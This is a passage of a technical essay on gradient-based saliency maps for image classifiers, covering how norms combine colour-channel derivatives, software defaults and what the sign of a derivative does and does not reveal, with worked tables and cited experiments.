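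The result also makes the description by Simonyan and colleagues precise. To first order, the smallest change that raises the score by $t$ has size $t / \|g\|_q$. Their map therefore ranks pixels by how little they need to change, provided the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes in the three channels. More simply, and without a budget, the ℓ∞ map ranks pixels by their most sensitive colour value.

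Which limit is most reasonable depends on the purpose. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) discusses this for whole images. One argument for limiting each value separately is that digital devices round every value, so they cannot register changes below a certain size. The paper calls separate limits reasonable but arbitrary, because what a person sees also depends on how many pixels change. Applied to a single pixel, the rounding argument supports the ℓ1 map rather than the maximum that Simonyan and colleagues used, since an 8-bit image rounds red, green and blue separately.

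All three derivations leave out the limits of the colour range. If a white pixel has three positive derivatives, no allowed change in its colour can raise the score, because all three values are at their maximum. Darkening it can still lower the score, so the norm still gives the size of the largest change, but not of the largest increase.

### Three pixels in four orders

Three pixels are enough to show how much the rules can disagree:

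| Pixel | Derivatives | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | 1.04 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| C | (0.8, −0.8, 0) | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Order, brightest first | | A, C, B | C, B, A | B, C, A | B, A, C |

Pixel A affects the score only through red, so all three norms give it the same value. Pixel B has a moderate derivative in each channel. Each channel runs from 0 to 1. If the total change across the three channels is limited to 0.03, the score can rise by up to 0.027 at A and 0.018 at B. If the limit of 0.03 applies to each channel separately, the maximum rise is still 0.027 at A but increases to 0.054 at B.

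The score rises when pixel C shifts from green to red. Under the Euclidean limit, the largest increase is 0.034, which comes from raising red and lowering green by about 0.021 each.

The signed sum in the last column measures how the score responds when all three channels change by the same amount, so that only the pixel's brightness changes. It is the right rule for somebody interested only in brightness, but it is not a norm, because it can be zero when the derivatives are not. At C, the effects of red and green cancel, so the signed sum makes C black even though C is the most sensitive pixel by the ℓ2 norm.

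### Why the maps usually look alike

In practice, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ maps of the same photograph tend to look similar, because the two norms cannot differ much on a list of three numbers:

$$\|g\|_\infty \le \|g\|_2 \le \sqrt{3}\, \|g\|_\infty$$

The two are equal when only one derivative is nonzero, as at A. They differ most, by a factor of √3 (about 1.73), when all three have the same absolute value, as at B.

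This limits which pixels can change places. Suppose pixel $u$ is brighter than pixel $v$ in the ℓ∞ map but darker in the ℓ2 map. Then

$$\|g_u\|_\infty \le \|g_u\|_2 < \|g_v\|_2 \le \sqrt{3}\, \|g_v\|_\infty$$

So if $v$ is brighter in the ℓ2 map, $u$ can be at most √3 (about 1.73) times as bright as $v$ in the ℓ∞ map. If $u$ is twice as bright as $v$ in the ℓ∞ map, it is also brighter in the ℓ2 map, whatever the colours. The same argument gives a limit of √3 for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 maps and 3 for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ maps.

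The number of pairs affected depends on how widely sensitivities vary within the image. If they ranged from 1 to 100, with their logarithms spread evenly, about 22% of pixel pairs would have sensitivities within a factor of √3 of each other. Not all of these pairs would swap order, because a swap also requires the right difference between the two pixels' colour derivatives. Swaps between neighbouring pixels with similar sensitivities may leave the map's overall appearance unchanged.

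Rescaling for display makes the maps even more similar. If the red, green and blue derivatives had the same proportions at every pixel, the maps from the three norms would differ only by a constant factor, which rescaling would remove. This is roughly true when a network responds to brightness and not to hue, because the three derivatives are then nearly equal. The maps still differ visibly if the network is sensitive to one channel in some regions and to all three in others. Relative to the one-channel regions, the three-channel regions are up to 1.73 times brighter in an ℓ2 map than in an ℓ∞ map.

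The limits are much looser for maps made from a layer inside the network. With 64 channels, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ can differ by a factor of 8, and with 512 channels by a factor of about 23.

### Colour axes and input scales

Red, green and blue are one set of axes for describing colour, and we could choose others. For example, we can replace red $R$ and green $G$ by the two values $(R - G)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(R + G)/\sqrt{2}$ and leave blue alone. This rotates the colour space without stretching it. If we put a step that converts the values back in front of the classifier, it gives the same score to every photograph as before, but its derivatives are now with respect to the new values:

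| Pixel | Derivatives after rotation | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.64, 0.64, 0) | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| B | (0, 0.85, 0.60) | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.45 |
| C | (1.13, 0, 0) | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

The ℓ2 values haven't changed, because a rotation preserves Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ order has changed from A, C, B to C, B, A, and the ℓ1 order from B, C, A to B, A, C. An ℓ∞ or ℓ1 map therefore depends partly on how the image file encodes colour, even when the classifier gives each photograph the same output under either encoding.

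This is a good reason to prefer ℓ2 if the map is supposed to show sensitivity to colour in general. It matters less if the concern is changes to the stored numbers, such as rounding errors, because these occur along the red, green and blue axes. The ℓ2 map is also unchanged only under rotations of the colour axes. The conversion to brightness and colour-difference values used in JPEG files also stretches the axes, so it changes the ℓ2 map too.

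Scaling the input values can have a similar effect. Rescaling the map for display removes any factor that the three channels share, but different factors for each channel can change how the pixels rank. Many ImageNet classifiers divide red, green and blue by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. These numbers differ by only about 2%, so it hardly matters whether one differentiates before or after this step. It could matter a lot for a satellite image in which one channel records infrared light on a very different scale.

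Equal Euclidean distances in red, green and blue also don't look equally large to a person. One can build a different measure of size into the map by giving each channel a weight $w_c$. If the size of a colour change is $\sqrt{\sum_c w_c \delta_c^2}$, the dual norm is

$$\sqrt{\sum_c \frac{g_c^2}{w_c}}$$

A channel in which changes count as larger therefore contributes less to the map. If a change in green counts as twice as large as the same change in red or blue, then $w = (1, 4, 1)$, and the values of A, B and C become 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89. The ℓ2 order C, B, A resulted from counting all three channels equally.

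### What current software does

Saliency tools have different defaults, but none of the five described here uses the ℓ2 norm. Xplique, a library for explaining neural networks, takes the maximum over the channels, and its documentation describes this as faithful to the original method. PyHealth, a library for medical data, and tf-keras-vis, which works with TensorFlow, also take the largest absolute derivative. A published MATLAB example, *compare gradient attribution maps*, adds up the absolute values instead, as does the saliency library from Google's PAIR group when it draws a greyscale map.

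By default, the saliency function in Captum, a PyTorch library, returns the absolute value of every derivative and leaves the three channels separate. Captum's plotting function then adds up the channels before drawing the map, so the two defaults together produce an ℓ1 map. Another plotting program may produce a different map, or an image in colour, from the same values.

So with default settings, pixel B would be the brightest of the three in Captum and the darkest in Xplique. A paper that describes its method only as "gradient saliency" with a standard library doesn't give enough information to reproduce the map.

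Changing one setting can also produce a rule that the user did not intend. In Captum, a user can set the saliency function to keep the signs, but the plotting function still adds up the channels and, by default, takes the absolute value of the total, so pixel C comes out black. In tf-keras-vis, a user can switch off the absolute value, but the program still takes the maximum, so a pixel with derivatives (−0.9, 0, 0) gets 0, while one with (0.9, 0, 0) gets 0.9.

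### Comparing rules on photographs

*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a direct test on photographs. It divides making a saliency map into two steps. The first extracts a list or table of numbers for each position in a chosen layer, and the second reduces each list or table to a single number. In this scheme, the map of Simonyan and colleagues extracts the gradient at each position and keeps the largest absolute value.

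Their own method, NormGrad, starts from a different question, namely how much each position in the image contributes to the change in the network's weights during a training step. In a convolutional layer, the contribution of one position is a table with entries $g_i x_j$, where $g$ contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs at that position, and $x$ contains the inputs from the surrounding patch. Rebuffi and colleagues reduce the table with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries:

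$$\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (g_i x_j)^2} = \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}\, \sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2} = \|g\|_2 \, \|x\|_2$$

NormGrad multiplies the ℓ2 sensitivity at a position by the strength of the signal arriving there. Rebuffi and colleagues chose a norm because it works for a vector or a matrix of any shape, whereas the maximum and the sum are hard to interpret for a matrix. This makes the norm convenient, but doesn't show that ℓ2 measures importance better.

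They evaluated the maps with the Pointing Game on 4,952 photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection. For each kind of object in a photograph, they made a map and checked whether its brightest point fell on such an object, with a tolerance of 15 pixels. The difficult cases are those in which the objects of that kind cover less than a quarter of the image and another kind of object is also present. The table gives the accuracy in percent for each rule at its best layer, for two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16:

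| Rule | ResNet50, all | VGG16, all | ResNet50, difficult | VGG16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, largest absolute value | 83.9 | 86.6 | 70.3 | 66.4 |
| Gradient, sum | 80.0 | 76.8 | 62.9 | 57.9 |
| NormGrad | 84.6 | 81.9 | 72.2 | 64.8 |

Taking the maximum was better than taking the sum at locating objects in all four cases, by 3.9 to 9.8 percentage points. It was also better in all four comparisons when Rebuffi and colleagues combined maps from several layers. As a baseline, always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.6% on all the photographs and 42.4% on the difficult cases.

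The sum in this test is a signed sum, not the ℓ1 norm, so positive and negative derivatives can cancel. In another test, they used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to compare VGG16's maps for the classes it found most and least probable, and the sum gave negatively correlated maps. A map made with a norm cannot show such a reversal, because opposite gradients have the same norm.

The best layers in the table also have between 128 and 1,024 channels, where the choice of rule can matter much more than for three colours. The result is therefore evidence against the signed sum for locating objects, but it doesn't show whether ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ is best at the input. Comparing NormGrad with the gradient with the maximum doesn't identify the best norm either, because NormGrad uses a different norm and also adds the factor $\|x\|_2$, and it did better on ResNet50 but worse on VGG16.

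### Using the duality to train networks with sparser maps

The dual norm has a practical use in training. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, wanted networks whose ordinary gradient maps are sparse, with a few bright regions and little scattered noise. Adversarial training changes each training image slightly so as to increase the loss $L$, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. If the change $\delta$ to each input value is at most $\varepsilon$, the duality gives

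$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon \|\nabla L(x)\|_1$$

Training on the changed images therefore has roughly the same effect as penalising the ℓ1 norm of the whole gradient, which tends to push many of its entries towards zero. With the usual loss, the penalty acts on the probability map of the correct class, because $\nabla L$ is proportional to the gradient of that class's probability.

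Other limits on $\delta$ produce other penalties. Gong and colleagues divided the image into patches and limited the ℓ2 norm of the change within each patch. The resulting penalty, called a group norm, is the sum of the patches' ℓ2 norms. It favours maps in which whole patches are bright or dark. They also derived the change that corresponds to the elastic net, a weighted sum of the ℓ1 norm and the squared ℓ2 norm.

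They tested these penalties with EfficientNet classifiers on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. The Gini index measures sparsity and is higher when a few pixels hold most of the map's total. DiffROAR measures whether a map's bright pixels carry more information about the class than its dark ones. It compares how well the class can be predicted after removing the one group of pixels or the other. Some of the results, all in percent, are:

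| Training | DiffROAR | Gini index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.81 | 46.53 | 89.04 |
| ℓ1, $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 | 2.95 | 56.73 | 90.46 |
| ℓ1, $\varepsilon$ = 0.10 | 1.97 | 65.53 | 78.85 |
| Group norm, $\varepsilon$ = 0.10 | 2.57 | 50.07 | 86.83 |
| Group norm, $\varepsilon$ = 1.00 | 0.40 | 52.70 | 83.80 |
| Elastic net, $\varepsilon_1$ = 0.01, $\varepsilon_2$ = 0.05 | 3.24 | 57.35 | 87.67 |

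A weak ℓ1 penalty improved all three measures. A stronger one made the maps even sparser, but it lowered accuracy to more than ten points below standard training and removed most of the gain in DiffROAR. The strongest group-norm penalty also made the maps sparser, but DiffROAR fell well below its value for standard training. Sparse maps are easier to look at, but these results show that they don't necessarily identify the informative pixels better.

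Gong and colleagues also used artificial images in which they knew which pixels distinguish the classes. The elastic net raised the share of these pixels that the maps highlighted from 44.47% to 65.65%, and the share of highlighted pixels that were correct from 16.22% to 31.29%. When the test also required the rest of the object to be marked as a separate, less important region, both measures fell slightly because the sparser maps left much of that region dark.

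A further experiment used a weighted ℓ2 norm to bring the maps closer to where bird experts look when they identify a species. The weights penalised the gradient in places the experts ignored. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest setting, the overlap between the brightest 5% of the saliency map and the brightest 5% of the gaze map rose from 33.42% to 50.62%, while accuracy fell from 67.58% to 64.99%.

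All these methods change the classifier but keep the same definition of the map, so they don't help explain a network already in use or show which norm should combine its colour derivatives. The duality also holds only to first order. When Gong and colleagues added the norm penalties directly to the loss in standard training, instead of changing the images, the maps did not become structured. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising a loss that contains the gradient's norm.

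## What the sign of a derivative says, and what a norm discards

A norm discards the signs of the derivatives, so an ordinary saliency map doesn't show whether raising a pixel's value would raise the class score (a positive derivative) or lower it (a negative one). The sign is useful for deciding how to change an image. It doesn't show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, though people also read it that way.

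### Opposite signs in flowers and molecules

Baehrens and colleagues kept the signs in their explanations. With two classes, a positive entry means that raising the feature makes the positive class more likely. With several classes, they differentiate the probability that the example does not belong to the predicted class, so a positive entry means that raising the feature makes the predicted class less likely. A norm gives the same map under both conventions, but readers of a signed map need to know which one it follows.

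They illustrated the value of the sign with the classic iris dataset, which describes 150 flowers from three species by the length and width of their petals and sepals. The task was to predict whether a flower was *Iris versicolor* or one of the other two species, *setosa* and *virginica*. Their classifier looked up the four most similar flowers among 100 training examples and misclassified 4 of 50 test flowers. Its output jumps from one class to the other, so it has no useful derivative, and they instead fitted a smooth function to its decisions and differentiated that.

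Petal size mattered most for both *setosa* and *virginica*, but in opposite directions. A *setosa* flower would look more like *versicolor* if its petals were larger, and a *virginica* flower would if its petals were smaller. Taking absolute values would reduce both explanations to "petal size matters" and hide that *versicolor* lies between the other two.

In their study of mutagenic compounds, Baehrens and colleagues compared the signs of the derivatives with existing chemical knowledge. Chemists had already identified ten of the substructures in the data as tending to make a molecule mutagenic (toxicophores) and five as counteracting some of these (detoxicophores). The derivatives were positive for nine of the ten toxicophores and negative for all five detoxicophores. When they ranked all 142 substructures by average derivative, the nine toxicophores had a mean rank of 19 and the detoxicophores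 a mean rank of 138, close to the 140 they would average if they filled the last five places. The tenth toxicophore, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st, and very few compounds in the data contain it.

A ranking by absolute value would probably have moved the detoxicophores to the top, among the substructures they counteract. A chemist who wants to make a compound safer needs to know which substructures to remove and which to add.

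Signs also make it possible to edit an example. Baehrens and colleagues changed images of handwritten twos and eights in equal steps along the signed gradient, which they calculated only once. Some of the twos gained the strokes they needed to become eights. Other digits never reached the other class, because the gradient describes the classifier exactly only at the starting image.

### Direction, colour and contrast

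The gradient for a 224 × 224-pixel photograph has 150,528 signed numbers. The saliency map reduces these to 50,176 non-negative numbers, one per pixel, which loses three kinds of information.

**The direction of change.** A bright pixel in the map may be one that should become lighter to raise the score, or one that should become darker. Samek and colleagues note this loss when they define their own maps. Without the signs, one can no longer predict how a given change to the image would affect the score. The map only limits the size of the effect. If $g_p$ is the colour gradient at pixel $p$, $d_p$ the change in its colour and $h_p = \|g_p\|_2$ its value in an ℓ2 map, then to first order

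$$|\Delta S| \approx \Big| \sum_p g_p \cdot d_p \Big| \le \sum_p h_p \, \|d_p\|_2$$

The two sides are equal only if every changed pixel moves along its own gradient or every one moves against it. For most changes, effects of opposite sign partly cancel, so the true change is much smaller than the limit.

Samek and colleagues describe the gradient at a pixel as a direction in the space of red, green and blue along which the prediction increases. A pixel with the derivatives (0.8, −0.8, 0) raises the score when it becomes redder and less green. One with (−0.8, 0.8, 0) raises it when it becomes greener and less red, and one with (0.8, 0.8, 0) when it becomes yellower. The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms each give all three pixels the same value. If a pixel's derivatives have three different nonzero sizes, there are 6 ways to assign the sizes to the channels and 8 ways to choose the signs, so 48 different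 colour gradients look identical in a map made with any of these norms. If the software takes absolute values but keeps the channels separate, only the 8 gradients that differ in sign alone look identical.

**Contrast between neighbours.** Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels in a row, and compare two scores:

$$S_{\text{edge}} = -x_1 - x_2 + x_3 + x_4, \qquad S_{\text{bright}} = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4$$

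The edge score measures how much brighter the right half is than the left, while the brightness score measures total brightness. Their saliency maps are identical, with a value of 1 at every pixel. But brightening all four pixels by 0.1 raises the brightness score by 0.4 and leaves the edge score unchanged, while brightening the right half by 0.1 and darkening the left half by 0.1 raises the edge score by 0.4 and leaves the brightness score unchanged. The signed gradient of the edge score changes from negative to positive between the second and third pixels, which shows that the score detects an edge there. Such patterns matter in practice because units in the early layers of image classifiers often respond to edges and corners.

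A norm can also erase the difference between classes. In a network with only two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients are exact opposites:

$$\nabla P_1 = -\nabla P_2$$

Any norm therefore gives the same map for "cat" as for "dog". The gradients of the two class scores aren't always exact opposites, but they can be close. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) reports this for a small network that sorts mathematical curves into two classes from a list of numbers, one for each prime. Early in training, the average signed maps for the two classes were noise. Three passes through the training data later, they were smooth and nearly mirror images of each other. Taking absolute values would have made the two maps look almost the same.

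### Testing the direction with black and white pixels

Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, proposed drawing two maps instead of one. With $g_{p,c}$ for the derivative at pixel $p$ in colour channel $c$, the positive and negative maps are

$$M^+_p = \max_c \, \mathrm{ReLU}(g_{p,c}), \qquad M^-_p = \max_c \, \mathrm{ReLU}(-g_{p,c})$$

They prefer separate images for positive and negative derivatives because a single greyscale image of signed values shows zero as medium grey, which makes unimportant pixels look important. At each pixel, the larger of the two values is the ordinary ℓ∞ value, so the pair contains everything in the usual map. A pixel with derivatives (0.8, −0.8, 0) appears in both images.

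To test the maps, Llorente and colleagues replaced pixels with black, starting with the brightest in the map, and recorded how often the network kept its original prediction. Blackening a pixel lowers its values, so the brightest pixels in the positive map should be those where this most harms the prediction. They also replaced pixels with white, which raises their values, so the negative map should do best in that test. The table gives the area under the resulting curve. A lower value means that the predictions changed after fewer replacements. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

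| Network and images | Black, ordinary map | Black, positive map | White, ordinary map | White, negative map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Small network, Imagenette | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained, Imagenette | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
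| ConvNeXt, pretrained, Imagenette | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

The signed maps did better in all twelve comparisons. This partly follows from the definitions, because the ordinary map also selects pixels with negative derivatives, and blackening those tends to raise the score. But a derivative only guarantees the effect of a tiny change, and turning a pixel black is usually a large change, so it is informative that the sign still predicted the effect fairly well.

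The experiment by Llorente and colleagues shows which pixels are vulnerable to which change. It doesn't support their stronger conclusion that the signed maps identify pixels that are more important to the network, because turning pixels with negative derivatives white is just as damaging.

Llorente and colleagues also tried a stricter version, the active map, which keeps a derivative only if it is larger for the predicted class than for every other class. With black replacement, it did worse than the positive map in four of the six cases and equally well in the other two. This is surprising, because a pixel that raises another class's score even more doesn't help the predicted class. But the active map sets many pixels to zero, so it can rank only about half the image. They also suspect that black and white are too extreme as replacements.

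The sign can also matter in methods that add up gradients from a series of images. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such a method, which weights each pixel by its squared gradient at every step. Restoring the sign to the weights improved the overlap between map and object on all six networks tested, from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the sign, object and background pixels both accumulate value along the series because there are no terms of opposite sign to cancel.

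### The sign of a derivative is not evidence for or against the class

A simple linear score shows why. Let

$$S = 2x_1 - 2x_2$$

and measure each pixel's contribution against a reference input, an image that stands for the absence of information. Here the reference is (0, 0), where the score is 0. Pixel values can be negative because many programs subtract the average colour first, so −1 means darker than average.

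| Input | Gradient | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | +2 | +2 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | (2, −2) | +2 | −2 | 0 |

At (1, −1), both pixels add 2 to the score, but at (1, 1) the second pixel subtracts 2. The gradient is the same at both points, so the gradient alone can't be used to distinguish them. Its sign therefore shows whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower the score, but not whether the pixel currently adds to the score or subtracts from it. Determining that also requires the pixel's value, which some methods include by multiplying the gradient by the input.

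The same thing happens with a handwritten 3. Samek and colleagues point out that the missing strokes on the left are strong evidence that the digit isn't an 8. Ink there would lower the score for "3", so one would expect a negative derivative at those pixels, even though the pixels, being blank, support the 3.

In one common case, the signs of a pixel's contribution and its derivative agree. If the score is linear, all pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and the reference is a black image, then each contribution is the weight times a non-negative number. With a different reference, the signs can differ. In the example above, a second pixel with the value 0.4 contributes −0.8 relative to black and +1.2 relative to white, while its derivative is −2 for both references.

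Samek and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the gradient does not directly indicate whether a region "contains evidence for or against the prediction". Later work has often conflated sensitivity with evidence. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues left absolute gradients out of their comparison because the absolute value makes it impossible to detect positive and negative evidence. It does, but keeping the gradient's sign would not have been enough to detect them either. The gradient-based methods they did compare also use the input's value or its difference from a reference.

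*Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) uses signed gradients to study networks that find blood vessels in three-dimensional images. The paper interprets a negative derivative as a sign that the voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) pushes the prediction towards "background". But the derivative only shows that making the voxel brighter would push the prediction that way, so a dark voxel with a negative derivative may well be helping the "vessel" class.

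*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) found no formal justification for treating a negative gradient as a negative contribution. It also proves that, in one gradient-based method, the sign can depend on how strongly the method perturbs the image. Changing that strength can therefore turn apparent support into apparent opposition, even when the network and the photograph stay the same.

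*Seeing Why* (2026) reports experiments on optical and quantum image classifiers for which each pixel's evidence for a class can be calculated exactly. Deleting the 5% of pixels with the most evidence for the true class reduced accuracy from 73.0% to 8.7% for the optical classifier and from 56.3% to 4.7% for the quantum one. Deleting the 5% with the most negative evidence instead raised accuracy to 97.3% and 94.0%. This can't be used to improve the classifiers, because choosing the pixels requires knowing the true class. The plain gradient, with or without its sign, was much worse at finding the important pixels, and for small deletions it was little better than a random order. These classifiers are unusual, but as in the two-pixel example, the gradient does poorly because it doesn't include the pixel's own value.

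Even a correctly measured contribution can change sign when one explains the class probability instead of the class score. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proves that a feature which weakly supports a class can receive a negative value once the softmax is included. For example, suppose the scores for "dog" and "cat" are 3 and 2 with a certain feature, and 2.5 and 0 without it. The feature raises the dog score by 0.5 but lowers the dog probability from 0.92 to 0.73, because it raises the cat score by 2.

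Reading signs as evidence also assumes that zero means "no information". Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, doubt this. They used networks trained on logical formulas, where the inputs that cannot affect the answer are known, and report that many methods gave such inputs scores above zero. There is also no agreed way to treat negative scores. Schwenke and Atzmueller compare leaving them unchanged, setting them to zero, and taking absolute values. Birchfield explains that Grad-CAM sets them to zero in its last step to keep only what contributes positively to the class.

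### Signs that hold whatever the magnitudes

A derivative's sign can depend on the exact values in the image. Atkey and Perera (2025), in *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation*, calculate with signs alone to find cases where it doesn't. Their method runs backwards from the score like ordinary backpropagation, but uses only the four symbols +, −, 0 and ?. Signs multiply by the usual rules. Adding + and + gives +, but adding + and − gives ?, because the sign of the sum depends on which term is larger in magnitude.

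Their example scores a 3 × 3 grid of numbers, which they number from left to right and top to bottom:

$$S = x_4 x_6 - x_2 x_5 + x_5 - x_1 - x_3 - x_7 - x_9$$

For the grid on the left, the score is 3. The ordinary derivatives are in the middle and the result of the sign calculation is on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 5 & 4 \\ 1 & 7 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -5 & -1 \\ 4 & -1 & 3 \\ -1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} - & - & - \\ + & ? & + \\ - & 0 & - \end{pmatrix}$$

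The two agree except at the centre. Raising $x_5$ raises the score at a rate of 1 through the term $x_5$ and lowers it at a rate of $x_2 = 2$ through the term $-x_2 x_5$, so the derivative is −1. If $x_2$ were 0.5, the derivative would be +0.5. The other signs stay the same as long as no number in the grid changes sign.

The two small ReLU networks that illustrated the gradient and the backward pass show both outcomes. They share the hidden units $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2)$. With the score $h_1 - 3h_2$, raising $x_1$ never lowers the score, because it can only increase $h_1$, which has a positive weight, and decrease $h_2$, which has a negative weight. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ may jump from 2 to 5 when $h_2$ switches on, but it is never negative. With the score $3h_1 + 5h_2$, both weights are positive, so the effects of $x_1$ through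 $h_1$ and $h_2$ have opposite signs and the sign calculation gives "?" (undetermined). The derivative is 6 at the input (0.5, 0.2) and −5 at (0.2, 0.5).

In a large image classifier, almost every pixel affects the score through many routes, some positive and some negative, so the method would probably return ? for nearly every pixel. Whether a ReLU is active also depends on magnitudes, so even a definite sign could change unless all possible routes agree. Atkey and Perera's example has nine inputs and no ReLUs, and they don't test the method on a trained network.

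### Splitting the score into two increasing parts

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, deal with opposing effects by separating them. They rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference of two functions, $S = g - h$, neither of which can fall when an input value rises. The predictions stay the same. The key step is the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b$$

For the single unit $S = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$, this gives $g = \max(2x_1, x_2)$ and $h = x_2$:

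| Input | $g$ | $h$ | $S$ | Gradient of $g$ | Gradient of $h$ | Gradient of $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, −1) |
| (0.2, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

At (0.2, 0.5) the unit is inactive and its gradient is zero, but the gradients of its two parts are nonzero. In deeper layers, positive weights pass each part to its own side and negative weights pass it to the other side, so all weights in the new network are non-negative.

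The example with two pixels shows that we can't read $g$ as the evidence for the class and $h$ as the evidence against it. There, $g = 2x_1$ and $h = 2x_2$, and each has the same gradient at (1, −1) as at (1, 1). The split also isn't unique, since adding the same increasing function to both parts leaves their difference unchanged. Zimmermann and Loho found that the gradient images of the two parts looked very similar in VGG-16.

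The exact split also causes numerical problems in a deep network, where the values and gradients become enormous because nothing cancels any more. Zimmermann and Loho subtract an offset during the backward pass, controlled by a number α. At α = 0 the result is the gradient of the split network, and at α = 0.5 it is a multiple of the original gradient.

In tests on ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, the brightest point of a late layer's gradient map fell on the object in 89.8% of cases at α = 0.5 and 95.6% at α = 0.35. The exact split, α = 0, scored only 40.1%, below the 45.8% of a random map. The gain therefore comes from a compromise between the two gradients. Scoring used the absolute values of the maps, so the improvement doesn't come from showing signs.

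Better localisation did not mean the maps highlighted the pixels the network relied on most. When Zimmermann and Loho replaced the highest-ranked pixels and measured the fall in the class score, the late-layer map scored at most 1.581, against 1.585 for a random order (higher is better). Maps from an earlier layer scored 2.186. A variant based on layer-wise relevance propagation hardly changed its ranking of pixels when they randomised the last three layers of VGG-16, so it can reveal little about what those layers learned.

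Zimmermann and Loho got a clearer separation by training new networks as a difference of two parts. They used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and gave the second part an inverted copy of each image, in which blank areas have high values. The first part's gradient then highlighted strokes that were present, and the second part's gradient highlighted strokes that were missing. This comes closer to showing what supports a digit and what is absent from it, but it requires a specially built network, and they present it only as a proof of concept.

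## When dropping the sign helps: contrast, cancellation and averaging

The sign of a derivative can flip between two photographs of the same kind of object because the lighting or background differs. Ranking pixels by their signed derivatives may then put the same feature first in one photograph and last in the other, and averaging the signed derivatives may cancel them to zero. Absolute values and squares avoid both problems, which is the best argument for discarding the sign.

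### A dark ball and a light ball

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that absolute values gave clearer maps of ImageNet photographs than signed values. They suggested that this may be because a network should recognise a ball whatever its colour, but the sign of the derivatives would depend on whether the ball is lighter or darker than its background. Lightening a white ball on a dark background makes it stand out more, so the derivatives would be positive, while lightening a dark ball on a bright background makes it stand out less, so they would be negative.

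A score with two inputs shows the effect. Let $b$ be the brightness of the ball and $a$ the brightness of the background:

$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) = |b - a|$$

| Photograph | $b$ | $a$ | Score | Derivative for $b$ | Derivative for $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light ball, dark background | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | +1 | −1 |
| Dark ball, light background | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −1 | +1 |

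The magnitudes are the same in both photographs, so a magnitude map shows both balls the same way. A program that displays only positive derivatives would highlight the ball in the first photograph and the background in the second.

For a single photograph, though, the signed map contains more information, because the opposite signs show that the score depends on contrast. The ball example shows only that a sign has no fixed meaning across photographs, which is a good reason to drop the sign before comparing or averaging maps, but a weaker reason to drop it when looking at one map.

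MNIST digits are always white on black, so the direction of the contrast never changes. Smilkov and colleagues therefore read positive derivatives as a positive signal for the class. This works for strokes, but not for blank areas that help identify the digit, such as the left side of a handwritten 3.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye. They considered quantitative evaluation of maps an unsolved problem, and did not report how often absolute values looked better. A clear picture can also be misleading, as guided backpropagation shows. Llorente and colleagues looked for other research on the sign in saliency maps and found only this brief discussion.

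*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* compares signed and absolute values on networks with a planted trigger pattern. All three gradient-based methods did better with absolute values on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. This fits the contrast argument, since a pattern can raise the score through dark pixels as well as light ones, and a signed ranking would put the dark ones last.

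### Averaging the maps of noisy copies

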